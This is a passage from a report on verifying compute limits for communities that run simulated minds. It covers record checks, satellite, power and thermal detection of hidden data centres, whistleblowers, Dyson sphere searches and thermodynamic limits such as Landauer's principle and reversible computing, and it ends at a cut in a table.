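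Cankaya describes a similar difficulty with failed record checks, which might result from cheating, faulty hardware or a mistake in the verifier's software. An agreement would not last long if every fault counted as a violation, but owners would have less reason to comply if they could blame any failure on a fault. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing in advance on how to investigate them.

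Random memory errors could hardly explain several failures in a sample of 3,000 records, so that excuse would be easy to reject. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one of which found at most about one such error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other at most about 30. If each accelerator counts as one device, the example site would have at most about 26 such errors a year. A wrongly recorded software version could explain the failures, and the community could show this by supplying the right version and repeating the test.

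Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly forceful responses, starting with a request for clarification. Arms control treaties have often relied on permanent expert commissions for this. The community might attribute the 2,000 mind-years to a month when a cooling fault made its chips inefficient, and the verifier could check this against temperature records.

If doubts remain, the verifier can investigate the suspicious part of the site more closely. It might check ten times as many records from one hall, replace the meters, or recount the processors. The IAEA similarly asks for a new physical inventory when a nuclear balance is unclear. This takes time and money, which gives operators a reason to keep good records. To settle a doubt about last year's computation, the verifier would have to rely on those records or see whether the excess continued under closer observation.

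The next step is to allow more intrusive checks. Automated tests that normally report only "pass" or "fail" could release more detail, and people could examine the declared work themselves. Baker and colleagues would start with the owner's employees, who may already have access, before letting the verifier's staff read the code. If the work includes minds, its data may contain their private thoughts, so the verifier should also have to justify reading them.

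In extreme cases, the verifier could demand that the community switch off some or all of its machines during the investigation. An AI company would mainly lose business. At a site that runs minds, a pause would stop any hidden suffering on those machines, but it would also interrupt the declared minds. The community would need time to save them before cutting the power, and could use that time to remove evidence. Inspectors would therefore have to be present during the shutdown and keep a sealed copy of everything stored on the machines.

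Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to deter owners from accumulating many small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. A community could, for example, lose permitted computing capacity in proportion to its average excess over several years. Averaging would protect honest communities from random errors, but if the verifier had underestimated the honest surplus, the scheme would penalise them every time.

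## Searching for computation outside the declared sites

Even if the processors at the example site match the register, the heat matches the electricity, and the declared work explains every operation, the community could own a second building with 1,000 accelerators. These measurements would not detect it, because they cover only what is inside the accounting boundary. Iraq's secret enrichment programme escaped routine inspection in the same way, and nuclear inspectors later gained wider access under the Additional Protocol. A verifier of computation would need similar rights, but would first have to know which places to inspect.

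### What a computing site looks like from above

Large sites are easy to spot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the features analysts can see in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area and often has a flat, pale roof. An electrical substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with large circular fans surround it. A hall of that size surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse. These guidelines have exceptions, such as sites in hot, dry countries that keep their substations indoors.

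Satellite images taken months apart also show construction. At sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, they showed differences between what companies had announced and what was happening there. But satellites cannot image the chips, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz have argued that it is hard to work out their number, type and power use from images. Analysts combine images with other evidence for this reason. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* profile uses images, a model of the cooling equipment, regulatory filings and data on chips to estimate that one site in Nebraska holds 199,000 H100-equivalents and supplies them with 237 megawatts.

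The Federation of American Scientists looked mainly at sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and warns that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signs. Epoch AI expects to miss some sites. 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters* quotes it as saying that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computation.

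### How detection weakens as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten tried to find the size at which searches stop working. They divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three problems: stopping monitored machines from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips outside those sites. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored machine is doing, they can switch it off. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. There is no such fallback for hidden machines, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of a treaty to fail first as smaller amounts of computation come to matter.

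A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat requires cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container, and its outdoor cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

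Joshua Clymer carried out the main test of satellite detection by building a classifier, a program that judges whether a building in a satellite image is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general, because a classifier that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

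Electricity records offer a second way to search. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a busy computing site draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which investigators could check one by one. They would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines; the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. A steady load of 100 kilowatts is far less distinctive, because millions of ordinary American businesses with refrigeration, telephone equipment or round-the-clock operations have similar demand. If investigators tested a million such customers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent, they would have 10,000 innocent buildings to visit. Utility records also omit any electricity that a site generates itself.

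The table converts these sizes into minds at the example community's ratio of one human-like mind per accelerator. The last column shows how long each site would take to reach the example threshold of 1,000 mind-years.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a search could find if nobody tried to hide the site | Human-like minds | Time to reach 1,000 mind-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large halls, substations and cooling plant | 100,000 | 4 days |
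| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too large for the building | 10,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 1,000 | 1 year |
| 100 | 100 kW | Nothing distinctive | 100 | 10 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides them. If owners do try to hide them, they think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. This gap might be acceptable for an AI treaty but probably not for a welfare floor, since a site just below the 10,000 mark could exceed the example threshold nearly tenfold every year.

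The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it rests on Clymer's analysis alone, which shows that sites of that size can be detected but doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. On the other hand, the effects of deliberate concealment are poorly understood, and legal or political obstacles could stop a technically feasible search.

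The computing capacity that fits below the satellite classifier's threshold is also growing, because the threshold is in megawatts and chips are becoming more efficient. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts can supply about 8,400 H100-equivalents at Omaha's current ratio and could supply about 23,000 at the projected ratio.

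A small community would be easier to search than a large country. If it had only 200 buildings with an electricity supply of 100 kilowatts or more, inspectors with a right of entry could visit them all. They would need only a reliable list of buildings and their supplies, and could do without a distinctive signature of computation.

### Heat seen from a distance

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more:

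radiated power per square metre = ε × σ × T⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε measures how well the surface radiates and is close to 1 for most building materials. At 300 kelvins, or 27 degrees Celsius, a square metre radiates about 460 watts. Warming it by one degree adds about 6 watts, which a good infrared camera can detect.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because processors produce a lot of heat that is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature stays within a narrow range all day, since the chips and their cooling run constantly.

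Thermal imaging works better for large sites than for small ones. Most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapour, so a thermal camera mainly detects the warm surfaces of the cooling equipment. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), the Landsat-8 satellite has a thermal resolution of about 100 metres, and cloud often blocks its view. If a 10-megawatt site had 1,000 square metres of cooling equipment 10 degrees warmer than its surroundings, all within one pixel, it would raise the pixel's average temperature by about 1 degree. A 100-kilowatt site with 10 square metres of similar equipment would raise it by a hundredth of a degree, much less than a sunny roof would.

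Sharper images can reveal smaller heat sources but don't show whether they are computers. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, so 10 square metres of warm equipment would fill most of a pixel and stand out clearly on a cloudless night, but so would the refrigeration units behind a supermarket. Heat can also be hard to distinguish from natural changes in temperature. Teague and colleagues calculate that heat spread through a large body of moving water can change the water's temperature by less than natural variation does.

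Near a suspected site, investigators can use sensors that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions from the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion, not to search, because someone has to place them nearby.

### People and paperwork

Baker and colleagues rely more on people than on satellites to find hidden sites. Three of their six main verification layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work, while they class satellite images as a less robust supplement. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and could start soon, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

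The chance that someone reports an undeclared site follows the same formula as the chance of finding false entries in the processor register. If each person who knows about a site independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure is 99 per cent for a group of 100 but only 23 per cent for a group of five. Both figures are probably too high, because real colleagues influence one another and an owner would choose the most loyal. A community whose members joined because they share its values may be especially unlikely to produce informants. The minds themselves would be the best witnesses, but those in a sealed simulation cannot contact a verifier.

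Rewards might encourage people to report violations. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and three whistleblowers later received a total of $83 million. Because a violator might stop its staff from contacting outsiders, Wasil and colleagues also suggest regular in-person interviews. Interviewers can compare accounts for inconsistencies, although they may not detect skilled liars. If the communities guarantee a right of exit, the verifier can also interview former members, who have less to fear.

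Purchases leave records even if no insider reports a hidden site. The verifier could compare imports with the declared stock of processors and ask banks to flag large payments for specialised hardware. Wasil and colleagues cite the Blue Lantern programme, in which US officials check before and after a shipment that buyers of defence equipment are genuine and use it as agreed. A verifier could apply the same approach to chillers and transformers, which a hidden site would need even if its operator made its own chips.

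How much these methods could find is disputed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and manufacturers' customer records would lead to the rest. This is far more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten's view of small sites, but the two are compatible because small sites hold a small share of the total. If the world has 20.2 million H100-equivalents, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use, the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000, which could run the same number of human-like minds.

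Combining methods helps as long as they fail for different reasons. If satellites have a 20 per cent chance of finding a site, purchase records 40 per cent and informants 50 per cent, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 76 per cent. But a small site has less cooling equipment, fewer deliveries and fewer staff, which lowers all three chances.

### Communities in space

A computer in space has no air or water to carry its heat away, so it must eventually radiate all of that heat. By the formula above, radiating 100 megawatts at 300 kelvins takes about 220,000 square metres of surface, or a panel 330 metres square that radiates from both sides. The panel would glow most brightly in the infrared, at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. A colder panel would need to be larger and would glow at longer wavelengths.

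Astronomers have spent decades looking for such a glow on a far larger scale. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that collect the starlight, and that astronomers elsewhere could detect the structures' waste heat. These hypothetical structures are called Dyson spheres, although the term also covers a swarm of separate satellites. Most of the recent searches use data from WISE, an infrared space telescope launched in 2009. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014), the first paper of a project known as G-HAT, puts WISE's sensitivity at 1,000 times that of the survey used in earlier searches.

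*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) started with about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). The team kept about 320,000 that WISE had detected at 12 and 22 micrometres, and compared each with 220,745 models of stars partly enclosed by structures at 100 to 700 kelvins. The models covered only structures that capture at least a tenth of the star's light, because those capturing less would add too little infrared to notice. About 11,000 stars fitted a model well. After removing stars in dusty regions and those with weak signals or blurred images, the team had seven candidates, all M dwarfs, which are small, dim stars.

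Follow-up observations have explained at least two of the seven candidates. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, reported James Webb Space Telescope observations of two of them. A distant, dusty galaxy appears about 1 arcsecond from each star. At 12 micrometres, WISE blurs together objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart, so it had recorded each star and its neighbouring galaxy as one object. A real Dyson sphere would have appeared less than 0.01 arcseconds across, and the stars themselves showed no sign of extra infrared.

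The other candidates may have the same explanation. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in another *Project Hephaistos* paper, examined all seven and three similar stars, and found otherwise normal M dwarfs with no clear reason for the excess. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough to account for the original seven by chance. Zackrisson and colleagues note that counts of brighter galaxies of this type are well below the number required, but think fainter ones could make up the difference.

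They also identify a statistical mistake that a verifier could easily repeat. The original team estimated the chance of a misleading galaxy near any one star at about 1 in 80,000. They applied it to the roughly 200,000 stars with infrared detections and got two or three coincidences. But a background galaxy can be the reason a star has an infrared detection at all, so the chance should be applied to all 5 million stars, which gives about 60. The true number is probably different, since many such galaxies would have failed the team's other tests. Still, anyone who searches millions of ordinary buildings for a few odd ones should expect many of the oddities to be coincidences.

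Searches of whole galaxies have found nothing either. Early G-HAT work could only exclude civilisations using more than about 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 galaxies and looked for infrared that these could not explain. In tests with artificial signals added to the data, this method detected structures using as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in galaxies that form few new stars. None of the 129 galaxies showed a signal, so the team infers with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain structures using a quarter of their starlight.

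*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) covers many more galaxies (about 20,000) and gives limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent. Curtis and colleagues object that these limits treat all the infrared from a galaxy as possibly artificial and divide it by the starlight of a typical galaxy instead of each galaxy's own. This method can set upper limits on waste heat, but it cannot identify a real case.

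All these searches are far too coarse for a welfare floor. The two M dwarfs that the Webb telescope observed give off up to about 3 per cent as much light as the Sun, or 10²⁵ watts. A tenth of that, 10²⁴ watts, could run 10²¹ human-like minds on today's accelerators at 1 kilowatt per mind. The example threshold corresponds to 1 megawatt for a year, which is 10¹⁸ times less power.

A verifier could make up much of the difference by moving closer, because a source looks four times as bright at half the distance. A telescope that can just detect 10²⁴ watts at 300 parsecs could detect 1 megawatt, radiated at the same temperature, from about 9 million kilometres. For a single mind using 1 kilowatt, the range would be about 280,000 kilometres. Infrared telescopes spread among the communities might therefore find a hidden site with 1,000 such minds, if the verifier knew what else was nearby.

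Asteroids would make it difficult to find undeclared computers by their heat. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, a dark rock 30 metres across absorbs about 1 megawatt of sunlight and radiates it again as heat. A solar-powered computer does the same with the sunlight its panels absorb, whether it is running minds, running weather forecasts or sitting idle. Suazo and colleagues face the same ambiguity around other stars, because their model of a partial Dyson sphere is mathematically identical to a model of a thin disc of dust. The verifier would have to examine an object's shape, surface and movements, or visit it, to tell whether it is a computer or a rock.

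## What the laws of physics let an energy budget prove

Every conversion from energy to minds so far has relied on the efficiency of today's chips. On that basis, a megawatt of unexplained power could run about 1,000 human-like minds. If the community has secretly built chips ten times as efficient, the same megawatt could run 10,000, and the verifier would underestimate the danger even with perfect meters. A limit based on physical law would hold for any hardware, including secret machines. The best-known candidate is the minimum heat a computer must release when it erases information.

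### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least a fixed amount of heat. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) derive this amount from a simple memory in which a particle sits in the left of two wells to store a 0 and in the right to store a 1.

If both positions are equally likely, the memory has an entropy of k ln 2. Entropy measures how many arrangements a system could be in, given what is known about it, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Now someone resets the memory to 0 without looking at it first. Only one position remains possible, so the memory's entropy falls to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain it by absorbing heat equal to their temperature T times the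 increase:

minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvins

The derivation assumes nothing about what the memory is made of, which is why the result could apply to unknown hardware.

Ordinary computers erase information all the time. An AND gate, one of the basic circuits in a processor, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Three different input pairs produce a 0, so the inputs can't be recovered from that output alone.

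Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, points out that a random bit unrelated to anything else in the computer is an exception, because it can pass into the surroundings and back without raising total entropy. The heat is unavoidable when the computer has calculated the bit from other bits, because the surroundings scramble it and destroy its correlation with those bits. Nearly every bit in a working computer is calculated from others, so the exception would save a community very little energy.

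Erasing a bit less reliably can release less heat. If a reset succeeds with probability p, the minimum heat is kT × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. A reset that works nine times out of ten needs to release only 53 per cent as much heat as a perfectly reliable one, but few programs could tolerate so many errors. Quantum computers are also bound by the limit when they erase information. Bedingham and Maroney (2018) proved in *The thermodynamic cost of quantum operations* that quantum operations generally release more heat than the limit requires, whereas ordinary computing can in principle come arbitrarily close to it.

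### Experimental tests

Bérut and colleagues built the two-well memory from a glass bead 2 micrometres across, floating in water. A laser switched rapidly between two spots about a micrometre apart, and the bead settled at one or the other. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier between the spots, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left, and restored the barrier. They repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. As they made the erasure slower, the average heat released fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

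Other teams have found the same minimum in electrical circuits, a trapped ion and tiny magnets. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) describes one test on magnets, which are closer to practical memory. Commercial designs may not get as close to the minimum. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) examines a silicon memory cell of the type used in ordinary computers. Even when researchers erased the cell so slowly that speed no longer mattered, it didn't reach the minimum, and its efficiency fell as they reduced its error rate.

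Dago and Bellon (2026), in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, erased a bit with 78 per cent of the minimum energy, but they conclude that the limit still holds once the information stored by the control circuit is included. They stored the bit in the position of a tiny vibrating beam. A feedback circuit created two wells for the beam, and the team made it wait until the beam had overshot the midpoint before switching wells. The delay drew energy out of the beam and cooled it. To apply the delay, the circuit had to remember which side the beam had come from, and erasing that memory also takes energy. A verifier who metered a memory but left its control circuits outside the accounting boundary could be fooled in the same way.

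### How many minds a megawatt could run

To turn the limit into a ceiling on minds, the verifier has to assume how many bits each operation erases. With 100 erased bits per operation, a mind at 10^15 operations per second must release at least:

100 × 10^15 × 2.9 × 10^-21 joules ≈ 0.3 milliwatts

A 1-megawatt discrepancy could then hide about 3.5 billion minds instead of about 1,000.

The figure of 100 bits is an assumption. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (Demaine, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) considers how many bits an ordinary processor discards in one calculation. A 64-bit calculation discards 64 bits if it only overwrites one stored number, but 4.3 billion if every transistor on the chip the paper examines loses a bit. A program that uses 8-bit numbers might overwrite only 8 bits. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed number of bits and the temperature.

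| Bits erased per operation | Minds per megawatt at 300 kelvins | Minds per megawatt at 30 kelvins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 billion | 3.5 trillion |
| 10 | 35 billion | 350 billion |
| 100 | 3.5 billion | 35 billion |
| 10,000 | 35 million | 350 million |

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit depends on the temperature at which heat finally leaves the accounting boundary. Suppose a computer runs at 4 kelvins in a building at 300. Each erased bit can release 75 times less heat inside the computer than it would at 300 kelvins, but a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to remove each joule. The building therefore gives off 75 joules for every joule the computer releases, which brings the minimum back to kT ln 2 at 300 kelvins. Real refrigerators need more work than this. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that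 uses an estimated five times the Landauer limit to flip at −269 degrees Celsius, about 4 kelvins. Including the refrigerator's energy considerably reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

A community in space could release its heat at a lower temperature without a refrigerator, but its radiators would have to be much larger. Lowering the radiator temperature from 300 to 30 kelvins raises the area needed to release a megawatt from about 2,200 square metres to 22 square kilometres, all of which would have to be shielded from sunlight. The colder machine could erase ten times as many bits with the same energy, but only a thousandth as many per square metre of radiator. If the verifier could measure the radiator's size and temperature, it could calculate both the heat released and the minimum heat per erased bit.

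Today's hardware uses far more energy than the limit requires. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (Ray and Crutchfield, 2022) reports that each step in today's logic circuits uses between 1,000 and 10,000 times kT ln 2, and that circuits of this type could never work accurately below about 100 times kT ln 2. One arithmetic operation takes many such steps and also moves data along wires, so an accelerator and its share of the server use about 350 million times kT ln 2 per operation.

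### Computing without erasing

The ceiling of 3.5 billion minds would be very loose, but it would hold if every computer had to erase bits. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts how Landauer considered a machine that kept a record of every step instead of erasing anything. He gave up on the idea because he decided the records would quickly fill the machine's memory.

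In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett found a way to clear the records without erasing them. The computer runs a calculation forwards and logs each step. It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards, using the log to undo each step. At the end it holds the input, the answer and empty memory for the next calculation. Because the log records how the computer produced each intermediate bit, the computer can return that bit to a known value without pushing any information into the surroundings. Frank concludes that reversible computing, as this is called, has no known minimum heat release that applies to every technology. A verifier therefore cannot use an energy reading alone to set an upper limit on how much computation took place.

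Bennett's method doubles the number of steps by running everything backwards, and its log takes up memory until the computer has cleared it. Demaine and colleagues found that the extra time and memory needed for reversible computing vary greatly between tasks. They list a reversible method for exploring a network that needs about as much of both as the ordinary method. But a standard method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points needs far more memory in its reversible form. For a network of 1,000 points, it stores roughly a billion numbers instead of a million. They also warn that if the machine's memory is limited, a general conversion to reversible form only delays erasure.

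A simulated mind that runs for years would have this problem, though the delay could still save a lot of energy. Suppose a mind's complete state takes 8 × 10^15 bits and its program would normally erase 10^17 bits a second. The machine could log 100 seconds of the mind's activity, copy its latest state, run the 100 seconds backwards to clear the log, and then erase the old state. It would erase 8 × 10^15 bits instead of 10^19, which would lower the minimum heat about 1,250-fold. The log could fill more than a million terabytes, and the machine would have to work about twice as fast to keep the mind at normal speed.

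Running the log backwards might also affect the welfare floor. If those 100 seconds were miserable, the machine would repeat them in reverse order, which might add to the misery. Bostrom and Shulman's view that running a program twice doubles the experience doesn't settle whether a backward run counts.

### The cost of speed and errors

Reversible computers still release heat, and they release more of it the faster they run. Most designs use adiabatic circuits, which raise and lower voltages gradually and return most of the energy to the power supply. The heat from charging a wire is roughly:

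heat per switch ≈ CV² × (RC ÷ t)

C is the wire's capacitance, V the voltage, R the resistance and t the time the circuit takes to charge the wire. Doubling the charging time halves the heat. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a design tool for such circuits, reports a roughly one-for-one trade between speed and energy.

Ordinary erasure similarly produces more heat the faster it is done, on top of the Landauer limit. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) gives the heat for a slow erasure lasting a time t as kT ln 2 + a/t, where kT ln 2 is the Landauer limit and a depends on the device. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing*, used measurements of an Intel processor to estimate a at about 10^-20 joule-seconds. At a billion operations a second, the extra heat is then billions of times the Landauer limit. The lowest value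 of a they knew of, from an experiment with magnetic molecules at about 1 kelvin, was about a billion times smaller than the Intel processor's. They suggest that quantum mechanics might allow values as low as Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, but know of no proposed device that would get there.

Errors are another source of heat. A reversible computer can undo a step only if it has a record of the step, and a random error leaves no record of its cause. The computer has to erase the error, which releases at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. Errors would affect even a machine made of perfectly elastic billiard balls, which could in principle compute without losing any energy. Bennett showed that the faint gravitational pull of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls' motion within a hundred or so collisions.

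Earley (2022), in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems*, combined speed and errors in a general proof. Earlier work by Levitin and Toffoli had assumed a fixed chance of error at each step, which gives a fixed cost per operation. Earley instead calculated how the chance of error depends on how fast the computer runs and how often it corrects itself. For a computer in thermal contact with its surroundings, the result has the form:

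heat per second ≥ constant × (operations per second)² ÷ number of parts

If the same machine runs twice as fast, its minimum heat per operation doubles, so its minimum heat per second quadruples. The ratio of minimum heat per operation to speed is a constant that depends on temperature and on how the machine is built.

The relationship limits how much computation a region with limited cooling can perform. Heat leaves through the region's surface, while the number of parts depends on its volume. A reversible computer's maximum rate therefore grows with the square root of the product of surface area and volume, or the radius to the power 2.5. The maximum rate of a computer that erases bits grows only with the surface area, or the radius squared. If both machines grow to 100 times their original radius, the one that erases bits can run 10,000 times faster and the reversible one 100,000 times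 faster, although each of the reversible computer's parts works at a tenth of its former speed.

### Heat, size and type of machine

To see what this means for a welfare floor, suppose a community builds a reversible accelerator that matches today's accelerators at full speed, performing 10^15 operations per second on 1 kilowatt. Running the chip at a tenth of that speed cuts the heat per operation to a tenth as well, so the chip draws a hundredth of the power. The community can make up for the lost speed with more chips.

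| Speed of each chip | Power per chip | Chips on 1 megawatt | Human-like minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 kilowatt | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One tenth | 10 watts | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| One hundredth | 0.1 watts | 10 million | 100,000 |
| One thousandth | 1 milliwatt | 1 billion | 1 million |

The power is the same in every row, so the verifier would need a count of the chips, not just a meter reading, to work out which row applies. If the verifier knew that the community had no more than 100,000 chips of this design, it could conclude that the megawatt ran at most 10,000 minds. The community would need over 10^16 chips to run more than the 3.5 billion minds in the earlier example. The verifier can therefore use an energy reading to set a limit on reversible computation only if it also knows how many parts the machine has and how much heat each part releases at a given speed.

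The second requirement is harder to meet, because a new type of part could change the numbers greatly. Ray and Crutchfield simulated a superconducting circuit that swaps the values of two memory states within nanoseconds, using less energy than it takes to erase a bit. The circuit briefly carries information in its momentum and finishes before its surroundings can disturb it. This doesn't contradict Earley's result, in which the constant depends on the hardware, but it shows that low heat doesn't always require slow operation. Ray and Crutchfield had built a similar device to measure erasure, but they only simulated the swap.

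### Reversible hardware today

Engineers have built reversible test chips since the 1990s but have not produced a commercial one. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that made adiabatic chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to circuits complex enough to sell.

DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle is the power supply. A reversible chip handles about as much power internally as an ordinary one, so it saves energy only if the supply can take most of it back on every cycle. The supply does this with inductors, which store energy briefly, but ordinary inductors lose too much of it. Superconducting inductors may be good enough for small chips that work at very low temperatures. One layer of them could serve a chip that controls quantum computers and uses at most 165 milliwatts. A leading AI accelerator,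 which uses about a kilowatt, would need hundreds of layers.

Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing, drew about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank, who works for the company, says it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling supply on the chip itself. Earley, a co-founder, told eeNews Europe that the engineers had concentrated on the supply and kept the logic to simple circuits such as adders. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before, but still had a challenge ahead.

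If hidden accelerators could save the same 30 per cent, an unexplained megawatt could run about 1,430 minds instead of 1,000. A verifier could allow for that fairly easily. Larger savings would probably need many more chips, since adiabatic circuits are slow, and *RENESIS* notes that reversible circuits also need extra wiring and steps to undo their work. A community that relied on reversible computing at today's level would be easier to detect through its purchases and buildings than through its power use.

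### Limits on speed and storage

Physics also limits how fast any computer can run and how much it can store, whether or not it releases heat. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with average energy E, measured from its lowest possible energy, can pass through at most 4E/h distinct states per second, where h is Planck's constant. One joule allows about 6 × 10^33 changes of state per second, which is enough for 6 × 10^18 human-like minds if each operation needs one change.

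Seth Lloyd applied this to a computer with a mass of 1 kilogram and a volume of 1 litre in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). If all of the computer's mass were available as energy, it could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second and store about 10^31 bits. Its temperature would be hundreds of millions of degrees, like that of a nuclear explosion. A limit that Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981 caps the information in a sphere according to its radius and total energy. For 1 kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, the cap is about 3 × 10^42 bits.

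These limits are far too loose for a verifier to use. By Lloyd's figure, one kilogram of hidden equipment could run 5 × 10^35 human-like minds, and by Bekenstein's it could store more than 10^26 copies of a human brain at one byte per synapse. The speed limit also depends on the energy the machine contains, not the energy it uses up, so in principle a computer could keep computing with the same joule indefinitely while the electricity meter recorded nothing.

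### Saving energy for a colder universe

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a civilisation might compute more with the same energy by waiting for the universe to cool. The faint radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvins and will get colder as the universe expands. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković calculated in 2017 that a civilisation that saved its energy until the distant future could erase up to about 10^30 times as many bits with it. They proposed that alien civilisations might already exist and be waiting quietly, which could explain why we see none.

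If they were right, annual limits on a community's energy use would be little protection in the long run. A community could comply for a very long time, store energy, and eventually run vastly more minds than its past consumption would suggest.

Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed the argument in a 2019 reply because it implicitly assumed that a computer can get rid of entropy only by sending heat into the background radiation. The present universe is full of systems far from their maximum entropy, and a computer can transfer its unwanted bits to those systems, one for one. It can do this at any time, and waiting for a colder background doesn't improve the exchange. A civilisation would therefore gain far less than the 10^30-fold advantage by lying dormant.

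The reply removes much of the reason to wait, but it also weakens the verifier's position. Blank memory is one example of a system below its maximum entropy. A computer could write its unwanted bits onto blank disks instead of releasing them as heat, so a strict ceiling would have to cover the community's blank memory as well as its energy. This hardly matters at present, because a mind that discarded 10^17 bits a second would fill 15 terabytes of disk in about a millisecond.

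Chips improve while stored energy sits unused, so the same store can power more operations if it is used later. The verifier should therefore record the store in units of energy and convert that figure into operations only when the community uses the energy.

### Choosing a ceiling

The verifier can choose how much to assume about a community's technology. Each row below gives the maximum number of human-like minds that an unexplained megawatt could run under one such assumption.

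| Basis of the ceiling | Minds per megawatt | What would make the ceiling too low |
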